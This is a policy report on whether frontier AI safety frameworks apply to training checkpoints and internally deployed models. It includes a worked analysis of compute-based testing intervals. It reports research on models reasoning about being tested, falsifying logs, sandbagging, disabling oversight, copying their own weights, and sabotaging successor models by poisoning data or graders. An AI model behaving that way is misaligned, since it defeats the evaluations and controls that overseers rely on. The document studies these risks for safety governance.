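# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks cover models still in training and models used only inside the company

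## From training run to release: the stages of a model's life and the duties attached to them

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a company that builds the most capable AI models will test them for severe dangers, and what it will do if it finds any. These dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI research that moves faster than people can supervise. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent research organisation that assesses AI risk.

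Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to adopt a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, relies largely on periodic public risk assessments called Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of 15 April 2025, ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, sets out protocols for detecting and responding to dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no new version appears to be public yet.

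By the time a model is released to the public, the company has trained and tested it and may have used it for months. Whether the rules cover that period depends on when they begin to apply.

### The stages

A model usually begins with pretraining. The company runs an enormous amount of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) until it predicts the data well. Safety decisions can come before pretraining. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 because it first wanted better protection for the weights and higher standards of alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend).

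A pretrained network continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. It also includes safety training, which makes the model decline dangerous requests. The model's abilities can keep growing throughout post-training. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run.

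Testers can evaluate a model's capabilities after post-training, when it resembles the eventual product, or at any earlier point. With OpenAI's Astra, training, testing and decisions about further training all overlapped within a few weeks. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that level for a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold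 over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved.

At some point the company lets its own staff use the model for their work, which is called internal deployment. This stage can last a while. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic and described three models that had finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, all three were still unreleased when METR published in early November.

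Limited outside access often follows. OpenAI, for instance, planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test GPT-6.1 Astra's cyber capabilities before deploying it. A company may also give a few chosen customers access before it opens the model to everyone. External deployment covers all access outside the company, from a handful of users to the general public. Outside testers are hard to classify because they are not employees but do the same job as the in-house testers. Some models reach the public later than planned or not at all. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives Astra as an example of a model the company has held back to meet its safety standards.

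### Checkpoints

Training changes a model in many small steps, and engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or snapshot, at intervals. Anyone with access can load a checkpoint and ask it questions, give it tools or test it, as they could with a finished model.

Engineers originally saved checkpoints so that they wouldn't have to restart a run from the beginning if hardware failed partway through. They also use them to compare one week's progress with the last, to go back when training has gone wrong, and to branch. Several attempts at post-training can start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and each attempt produces its own saved copies. One run can therefore yield dozens of models that differ slightly or a lot, and the company picks the one that the public comes to know by name.

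Some of these copies predate any safety training. Testers have good reason to want them, because they can learn little about whether a model could help build a weapon if it refuses to discuss one. The most permissive versions of a model therefore exist inside the company, before release. A reassuring result for one checkpoint does not necessarily hold for the next, which may have had another month of RL.

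Developers already use checkpoints in safety work. In guidelines of September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and find gaps. The guidelines covered only RL training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Two months later, OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors access to "model checkpoints" and other internal material, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testing every checkpoint is possible, though developers may have reasons not to do it, most obviously cost.

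"Checkpoint" has a second meaning in the changelog of Anthropic's policy, where a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities is a level of ability that prompts further evaluation, not a saved copy of a model.

### Internal deployment

OpenAI's November post divides a model's history into three stages, with a safety review before a model can advance to the next. In research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxed environments. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, models become more broadly available to people and organisations. Anthropic also treats the start of internal use as a separate step, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before it.

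OpenAI's definitions include "use" in both the research and internal stages, but the two differ in the purpose of the work and the setting in which the model does it. A fairly reliable way to tell the stages apart is to look at what happens to the output. In training, a grader scores it, and the score is used to update the weights. In testing, people study it to learn about the model. In internal deployment, the company uses the output itself, for example by putting code into a product or using an analysis to make a decision.

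Internal use can range from one engineer with a chat window to many agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) working on the company's servers. The number of users is the easiest thing to count, and it matters because more users mean more unforeseen uses and more places where a flaw in the model can do harm. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that 98% of its employees used its Codex agents, although Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure came from the company itself. People outside OpenAI use Codex too, so the figure shows how widely agents are used within the company, not how many employees run unreleased models.

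Access probably matters more. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model's autonomy determines how much of that access it can use before a person notices. A chatbot's user reads each answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions between human checks.

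The remaining feature, peculiar to AI companies, is that staff can use a model to build its successor. Anthropic gives particular attention in its policy to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, because a misaligned one (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could manipulate how the company trains later models and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Such use is already considerable. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are not very good at estimating such gains. But even a much smaller speed-up would mean that an unreleased model had a large influence on the next one.

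The line between testing and internal deployment is blurred in practice. A researcher might load a checkpoint from the middle of an RL run and ask it to explain a bug in her training code. If she only wants to see how well it does, this is a test. If she then fixes the bug on its advice, the model has done some work for the company. It would still be strange to call one conversation a deployment, because she is the only user, the model has no access to anything, and she reads every word it writes.

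Suppose an agent running on the same checkpoint has write access to the company's repository and edits code overnight. By morning, dozens of its changes are in systems that everyone else relies on. The team might call this a trial on realistic tasks, and may even feed the logs back into training. It is still internal deployment, because the company keeps the agent's work. If the code trains or tests the next model, this is close to the riskiest kind of internal deployment. A rule that depends on what the team calls the activity could miss this case, while a rule that covered every use of a checkpoint would also cover the researcher who asks it a single question.

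### Thresholds and duties

Much in the frameworks depends on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold covers those that could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

A score alone rarely settles whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The doubling must be plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)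 agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The condition about pace also need not concern an existing model, so a company can evidently cross the threshold before it has finished the model that would justify saying so. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

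Crossing a threshold is one kind of trigger, meaning an event or finding that makes some duty due. A planned release can be another, and so can the mere passing of months. The duties themselves come in four kinds, and a framework may impose any of them without the rest:

- To evaluate: the company must test the model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and assess the results.
- To safeguard: it must restrict the model, monitor its use, or protect its weights from theft.
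- To decide: named people must approve or refuse the next step. At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and settle the development or deployment plans that depend on it.
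- To publish: it must tell the public what it found or did. Anthropic owes a Risk Report every three to six months, whereas OpenAI has undertaken to publish its findings with each frontier release.

A framework can "cover" a model without all four duties applying to it. Suppose that OpenAI tests a new model, finds it at the High level in cybersecurity, and then keeps it in the research environment, where nobody uses it for practical work. OpenAI has evaluated the model, but the general rule of its 2025 framework calls for safeguards at the High level before deployment. Since the model is not being deployed, the rule does not require those safeguards, and there is no deployment for the Safety Advisory Group to consider or for the leadership to approve. Without a release, OpenAI also has nothing to publish.

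If the result is Critical, safeguards are required during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. OpenAI's commitment to publish still applies only when a model is released. OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible Critical rating while the model was in development, but that commitment did not require it to.

The example works only because the staff don't use the model. Once they do, the answer depends on whether "deploy" in the framework includes deployment inside the company. Checkpoints raise a similar difficulty about what counts as a model. So there are two questions to answer for each duty in each of the three frameworks. Does it apply to checkpoints, so that a company must evaluate, safeguard, decide or publish during training? And does it apply to internal deployment, when the only users are the company's own staff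 and systems?

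## The argument for testing before release, and the objections to it

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company can put the public at risk merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Car makers, by contrast, run crash tests before selling a car because the danger falls mainly on the people who will ride in it. METR observed at the time that many safety frameworks, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, focused on testing before public release, as did its own past work.

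The argument for starting earlier has four steps:

1. Dangerous abilities or tendencies can appear while a model is still in training.
2. They can do serious harm even if the company never releases the model.
3. A test just before release cannot undo that harm.
4. So a rule that makes testing due only at release comes too late.

The dispute is over whether testing before release is enough. METR considers such tests probably necessary, since they can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or learning from it how to build weapons of mass destruction.

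### Dangerous abilities and tendencies can appear during training

Few would dispute that a model acquires its abilities in training, before it is released. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model.

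A model's tendencies (what it is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do) also shift during training in ways nobody planned, though this is less obvious. The best evidence comes from an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined the same training run more closely.

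The run was a stretch of RL in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It aimed purely at capability and came before any safety training. The researchers put checkpoints from the run through alignment evaluations, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model privately fills in a survey that will decide what powers it gets later. It must then give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board", which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking, and the testers check whether the copy is honest. In another, the model has to fix a software problem that has no solution, and the testers check whether it claims success.

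They also read the model's written reasoning and counted how often it remarked that it was in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although the training included no alignment exercises. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to call everything an alignment test.

The researchers also tracked a broader category, "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or monitoring outside the task as described. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. It also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In another test, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, and reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over the run. There was no such increase when they told the model that a low score would block deployment.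 The increase seems to have depended on the model having a reason to do badly.

This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The researchers studied only one run in depth, though they say that more recent RL runs also showed more metagaming as training went on. They could count metagaming only when the model wrote it down. Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked outright, which suggests that its inclination to mention tests changed more than its ability to recognise them. Metagaming was also only loosely linked to misbehaviour. In the survey test, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated with no significant net change, while in many of the alignment tests it rose or stayed similarly high. The post says that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

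The experiment shows that an unplanned tendency grew roughly tenfold within one training run, but it is much weaker evidence about dangerous tendencies. The tendency to remark on tests matters mostly because it can make test results less reliable. The earlier research found that such remarks influenced how often the finished o3 misbehaved, and if a model behaves well only when it expects a check, testers learn little about how it will act without one.

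One objection to testing during training is that unfinished models give misleading results. A checkpoint may fail a task because it has not yet learned to use tools properly, or because testers have not had time to find the prompts that elicit its best performance. The company then takes the low score as a sign of safety. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) counted adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations, and judged that many of those assumptions could not yet be well justified. They were discussing evaluations in general, so the doubt also applies to finished models.

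Poor elicitation is also mainly a reason to doubt low scores. If a half-trained model can already plan a serious cyberattack, better prompts are unlikely to make it less capable. A test during training can therefore reveal a dangerous capability, even if a low score on the same test would not be enough to rule one out.

The problem is worse for tendencies, because a checkpoint can make the released model look either more or less prone to misbehave than it is. OpenAI reports results for o3 from a test in which the model records measurements above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. A late checkpoint from the capability training misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the released model. But in a test where high scores would supposedly lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% at the checkpoint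 to 10.8% in the released model.

A checkpoint test can't replace a test of the final model, but it can show what the later training changed. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% along with the misbehaviour, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing such thoughts down. Someone who saw only the released model would not know to ask. The worry about hidden reasoning is plausible. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to keep things out of it.

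### Models can do harm without a release

METR named three routes to harm: theft, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Later work has described these in more detail and given more weight to the effects of automated AI research.

Theft is the simplest risk. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals. METR points out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the risk from use by withdrawing the model from the public or telling its staff to stop using it, but once the model has been trained, its weights are worth stealing even if nobody ever runs them.

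Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the measures needed to protect a very capable internal model, including development machines with no connection to the internet, hardware that prevents copying of the weights, and monitoring for disloyal insiders. These measures are expensive and slow the work down, while companies that deploy first gain a competitive advantage.

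The risk of theft is a weaker argument for early testing than it may appear. Delaney and colleagues believe that an internally deployed model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. A model can be stolen before or after release, and testing doesn't prevent theft. The right response is mostly better security, and the company needs early test results only to judge how much security to give a model.

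Misuse by staff is a risk more specific to the period before release. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. Some employees can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, gives the example of an employee who instructs the model to always act in that employee's interest.

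They worry more that a company's leadership, or any small group with sole access to a system far ahead of everyone else's, could accumulate economic and political power without outsiders noticing and, in the extreme case, attempt a coup. This is speculative, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little is publicly known about how companies use their internal models. METR's milder claim, that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems, is easier to accept.

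An obvious objection is that internal users are few and trusted. A company knows its employees and can monitor them, and it loses useful research if it restricts them as tightly as anonymous customers. Kwon and Casper themselves give this as the reason companies accept weaker safeguards internally. It seems right to judge employees and outside users differently when the risk is casual misuse.

Limiting use to a few trusted employees is a much weaker safeguard against sabotage by the model itself. Delaney and colleagues assess any potential culprit, human or AI, by whether it has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Vetting employees addresses only the human motive, and trusted employees are the people who give a model access to code and training systems. Stix and colleagues add that other AI systems may increasingly be the users of an internal model, perhaps the only ones. Having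 few users can also increase the risk, because fewer people are in a position to notice a problem.

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the term "self-exfiltration" for a model leaking its own code and "successor sabotage" for a model corrupting the development of later models. According to Delaney and colleagues, whose guide also came from the think tank, a model could sabotage its successor by poisoning the synthetic data or RL tasks it helps produce, or by tampering with the AI graders that score the successor. Such damage could build up over generations of models and be hard to detect.

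A model that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to share its developers', is the most likely to do this without being caught. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The researchers had set up these situations, and some of the scheming was incompetent. The experiments show that models can behave this way under suitable conditions, but not how often they would in ordinary internal use.

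A model can also act on outside systems without any hidden goal. An agent with a task, credentials and a network connection may go further than anyone intended. This could happen in training as well as in internal use, since agents in RL runs also have tasks to finish, and OpenAI advises developers to attack their own sandboxes, which implies that sandboxes have gaps. The policy papers contain less about such cases. Delaney and colleagues, for instance, concentrate on intentional or goal-directed behaviour and exclude plain errors, such as faulty code from a model that isn't capable enough for the task. An agent that oversteps its limits to complete an assigned task falls somewhere between the two.

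Finally, if each model helps to build a better one, progress can speed up inside the company without people outside seeing it. Stix and colleagues note that progress in AI has so far been publicly visible and fairly predictable, which gives governments some chance to prepare. Faster internal research would remove that chance, and staff might also struggle to check work that AI systems produce at superhuman speed. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of what the public eventually gets, so outsiders have reason to care about it even if every released product is safe.

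Stix and colleagues expected competition to make companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, since a public model also helps rivals. The record is mixed. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, while Delaney and colleagues report that METR had three weeks to test GPT-5. They believe the internal period has generally become shorter. But the three Anthropic models that METR investigated were still unreleased in November 2026.

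### A test at release cannot undo the harm

If a company tests a model in May, the test comes too late to stop someone from copying the weights in March or an employee from using the model to plan an attack in April, though it does show what the stolen model can do. METR says testing before release does "nothing" about internal misuse that happens before the testing, or about a model that misbehaves in training or internal use.

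Sabotage may also make the release test unreliable by the time it is run. A scheming model could do badly on a test of weapons knowledge to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Stix and colleagues conclude that scheming can undermine every other evaluation, so a company should check for it before letting a model help with research. A clean result at release is also weaker evidence if an earlier model helped write the tests, because that model may have sabotaged them.

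One could defend testing before release on the grounds that the tests don't need to undo harm, only reveal a problem in time to contain it. A company that discovers a bad tendency can go back through the model's work, repair the code and retrain the model. This defence is reasonable if the damage stays within the company's own systems, but the company cannot by itself reverse the theft of model weights or a break-in at another organisation. The defence also assumes that the model will be released. If a company keeps a model for internal use indefinitely, a requirement to test before release never applies.

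### When testing should start

The argument shows that release is too late to start testing, but it doesn't establish when testing should start, and its supporters disagree about that. At a minimum, METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use, which would not cover the first few users. It would also like companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Between the forecast and the test, it recommends better security, internal monitoring and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

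Stix and colleagues want the model tested before any internal use. An Internal Deployment Team would check the model for scheming and check whether the company's controls would hold if the model tried to evade them. The team would report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, preferably made up of independent experts, which would decide whether staff may use the model, who may use it, and for what. Stronger safeguards would apply only if the results crossed a threshold set in advance, which they call a tripwire. Selected staff and government agencies would receive a description of the model before its internal deployment. The proposal thus includes all four duties, although publication is limited to those recipients. The board is the proposal's weak point because a company that appoints a board can usually also overrule or dissolve it, a risk that Stix and colleagues acknowledge.

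IAPS proposes a larger role for government. It recommends security practices like those used in nuclear and biological laboratories, and wants the US government to evaluate more internal systems and provide intelligence to help companies defend themselves.

The guide by Delaney and colleagues relies on written reports. A company would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has had training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If so, the company would check whether its existing safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) still holds, and if not, update it within 14 days. It would also have to produce some report every three months regardless. The scheme is practical, but two weeks is a long time for an agent with access to a company's code. The deadline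 makes sense only if the company also argued that the model was safe at the time it deployed the model, as the guide asks elsewhere.

The blurred line between testing and internal deployment is a problem for all of these, because a test due "before internal use" can be missed. One solution Kwon and Casper consider is to draw the line according to whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are relevant to the risk, but outsiders would struggle to verify them. A limit on the total computation a company can use to run a model before testing it would be easier to verify and harder to game, but might have little to do with the actual risk. Kwon and Casper set out these trade-offs without choosing between the options.

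### Cost, secrecy and small changes

Someone who accepts that testing at release is too late may still think that requiring earlier tests would do more harm than good. Thorough tests take experts, computing power and time, and a company that has to test more often may test less well. Anthropic cited rushed testing as its reason for lengthening the interval between its own evaluations.

None of these proposals requires a full set of evaluations at every checkpoint. The objection would be strong if one did. Delaney and colleagues would let a company reuse recent results that remain valid and report only on its riskiest internal system. They also describe a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, including a search for sandbagging, that Anthropic carried out before its staff began to use the model. A day is too short for careful elicitation but long enough to find out whether a model needs a closer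 look, so a company can reserve the expensive tests for models that do.

The objection about trade secrets applies only to the duty to publish, since a company can test, restrict and make decisions about a model without telling anyone. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their models and methods secret, and that anything they give a regulator could leak. They reply that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have faced similar problems, and that regulators in those industries inspect confidential material without making it public. Building such arrangements takes secure facilities and expert staff.

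Companies can publish less and still disclose useful information. METR, which concedes that secrecy provides some security, asks companies mainly to disclose how they will make decisions and deal with risks. Delaney and colleagues would put defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a detailed account would help those insiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers the benefits and risks of disclosing a model's capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, in both public documents and private reports. California and New York already require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but a regulator with only a summary still has to rely on the company's own account of what its models can do.

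The last objection is that most checkpoints differ little from the one before, so testing them again is a waste. Delaney and colleagues partly agree, and would not require a new report for a bug fix or a single added tool. But small changes add up. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be substantially more capable, yet the company can truthfully say that no single change was important. Teams can also split one assessed model into several variants that then develop separately.

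The o3 run is an example of such drift. In the log test, metagaming rose steadily through the capability training, so comparing each checkpoint with its neighbour could easily have missed it. Comparing each checkpoint with the last model the company tested makes more sense. Delaney and colleagues add the three-monthly report to catch changes that nobody thought worth reporting at the time. Either way, someone has to decide how much further training can happen, or how many months can pass, before the old results no longer count.

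## Evaluation intervals measured in computation and time

In the first versions of their frameworks, published between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a multiple of training computation after which they would test again. Two of them also set an interval in months. These rules did not depend on a model's release, so on paper they applied to models still in training.

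### Effective compute

Computation, usually called compute, is the amount of arithmetic a company spends on training a model. Models generally become more capable with more of it. But better training methods can produce the same model with less arithmetic, so a rule that counted only the arithmetic would miss part of the progress. The companies therefore used *effective compute*, which combines the two:

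effective compute = computation used × gain in algorithmic efficiency

An efficiency gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much computation as the old one to reach the same performance. In a note to its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of using three times as much computation with methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup".

Computation works as a measure during a training run because it accumulates steadily and engineers can count it as they go. They know roughly when the new model will have used four times as much as the last one, so they can prepare the tests and book the testers. Release dates and new models are less dependable triggers, because a release date can move and what counts as a "new model" depends partly on naming. The companies used multiples rather than fixed amounts, presumably because a model's performance tends to improve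 in fairly predictable steps each time its computation is multiplied.

Anthropic's stated reason for regular intervals was that they limit how far a model can overshoot a dangerous level before anyone notices.

The efficiency gain is the harder part of the formula to determine because it can't be measured directly. Anthropic proposed in 2023 to infer it from performance, for example from how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In principle, engineers train several models with the old methods, using more computation each time, and plot how well each one predicts the text. They then test a checkpoint of the new model and use the plot to estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to do equally well. That amount is the new model's effective compute.

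The companies did not all define "effective compute" the same way. Google DeepMind described it as a single measure of performance that accounts for model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and computation. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large, which is roughly what results from dividing the extra computation evenly between a bigger model and more data (the square root of 6 is about 2.4). OpenAI used the term without defining it. By 2025 Anthropic planned to measure performance on data related to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, but it called this an open research question and said it might replace the measure. A 2× increase at one company and a 4× increase at another may therefore not be directly comparable.

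### The first rules

Anthropic (2023) made the clearest commitment in version 1.0 of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It committed to an evaluation "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It also committed to evaluating every three months to track improvements in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and in the tools that models use.

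It is unclear how the two intervals fit together in a long pretraining run. If three months pass before the model reaches the 4× mark, Anthropic's wording suggests that a test is due, because it introduced both intervals with "During model training and fine-tuning". But Anthropic said the three-month interval was for monitoring fine-tuning and tools, and there may be little of either to monitor until pretraining ends.

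In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI committed to running evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This "would include" testing "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The word "would" makes the 2× figure look more like an illustration than a fixed schedule. OpenAI also stated that its processes applied to training runs, and gave checkpoint testing as an example.

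In its own, firmer summary, OpenAI promised to evaluate all frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI set no calendar interval for the tests, but its Preparedness team had to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, when Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the first version of its framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. In the framework, the company said it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It hoped to have the framework in place by early 2025. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported the same day that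 the models "will be reevaluated" at these intervals, which is firmer than the aim Google DeepMind stated.

| Company and date | Interval in effective compute | Interval in time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | Three months | Commitment |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2×, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None for tests | Commitment to test during training, with 2× as one of the occasions |
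| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Aim |

A bad result on these tests could stop a training run. If Anthropic's tests gave a warning and the necessary security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights and convene senior staff to decide whether to delete them. OpenAI would stop developing a model whose risk remained Critical even with safeguards, except to make it safer. Google DeepMind would pause development or add precautions, such as more precise tests.

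So under the first frameworks, a company's duties to apply safeguards and make decisions depended on what it found during training. The commitments to publish those findings were weaker. Anthropic promised to share its results publicly "after model deployment where possible", so the public might not learn of a mid-training result until months later, if at all.

### A worked training run

Suppose the last model a company tested used 1 unit of computation, and its next model will use 20. Suppose also that the algorithms are unchanged, so effective compute is the same as ordinary computation. If the company tests each time computation grows by a factor of *k*, it tests at *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on, up to 20 units.

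| Rule | Tests due at (units) | Share of the run completed | Growth between the last test and the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2× | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 1.25× |
| Every 4× | 4, 16 | 20%, 80% | 1.25× |
| Every 6× | 6 | 30% | 3.3× |

Under the 4× rule, 60% of the run's computation falls between the two tests. Under the 6× rule, the company tests once, at 30% of the run's computation, and then more than triples that amount without having to test again.

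None of the three rules requires a test of the finished model, because 20 is not one of the multiples. This would rarely matter for a model meant for the public, since the company would normally test it before release anyway. But if only the staff use a model, its finished version could go untested.

Better algorithms make the tests happen earlier in the run. If the new methods are twice as efficient, the same run ends at 40 units of effective compute. The 4× tests then fall at 10% and 40% of the run, and the 2× tests at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The 6× rule now requires two tests, at 15% and 90%. Effective compute has this advantage over a plain count of operations only if the company notices the efficiency gain and estimates it correctly.

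The example also treats a checkpoint at 4 units of a 20-unit run as equivalent to a finished 4-unit model, which is not quite right. Anthropic warned that performance may not rise in step with computation mid-run. To keep unfinished models from scoring misleadingly low, it promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, and expected that higher safety levels might require full fine-tuning.

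Anthropic also allowed testing in stages. Testers might begin with a simple multiple-choice test and move on to a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. For a model far from any threshold, two or even four rounds of testing in a training run therefore need not cost very much. Testing costs more when a model gets close to a threshold, which is also when the company most needs the results.

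### When a small amount of computation makes a large difference

Suppose the company adds an RL stage to the 20-unit model. The stage raises the total computation by 5%, to 21 units, and makes the model much better at finding flaws in software. The next tests are due at 32 units under the 2× rule, 64 under the 4× rule and 36 under the 6× rule, so no rule based on a multiple requires a test.

Testing the model just before the RL stage and counting from there doesn't help much. To trigger another test under the 2× rule, the RL stage would have to use as much computation as all the earlier training combined. It would have to use three times as much under the 4× rule and five times as much under the 6× rule.

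Effective compute should arguably register the change, but the measurement suggested in Anthropic's 2023 definition could easily miss it. If 1 unit of RL improves the model as much as another 60 units of pretraining would have, the company has found a far more efficient method, and the model's effective compute has quadrupled. The definition did include improvements in fine-tuning. But the suggested measurement was how well the model predicts unseen text, and RL can make a model a much better hacker without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

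In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining. It measured fine-tuning and other improvements in calendar time, explaining that it did "not yet have a metric" that could estimate their effect more precisely.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also required testers at the end of pretraining to allow for small later improvements. It counted a model as having reached the next safety level if extra post-training could get it there for less than 1% of the model's total training cost. In the example, 1% is 0.2 units, and the RL stage uses five times that.

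This leaves the time and judgement clauses. A time clause will eventually require a test, but perhaps not soon enough. If the company last tested the model on 1 March and the RL stage ends on 30 April, a three-month rule requires the next test by 1 June, so staff could use the improved model for a month before the test. Under a six-month rule, they could use it for four months. The tenfold rise in o3's remarks about being tested took place within one stretch of RL, and there is no reason to expect such changes to coincide with scheduled tests.

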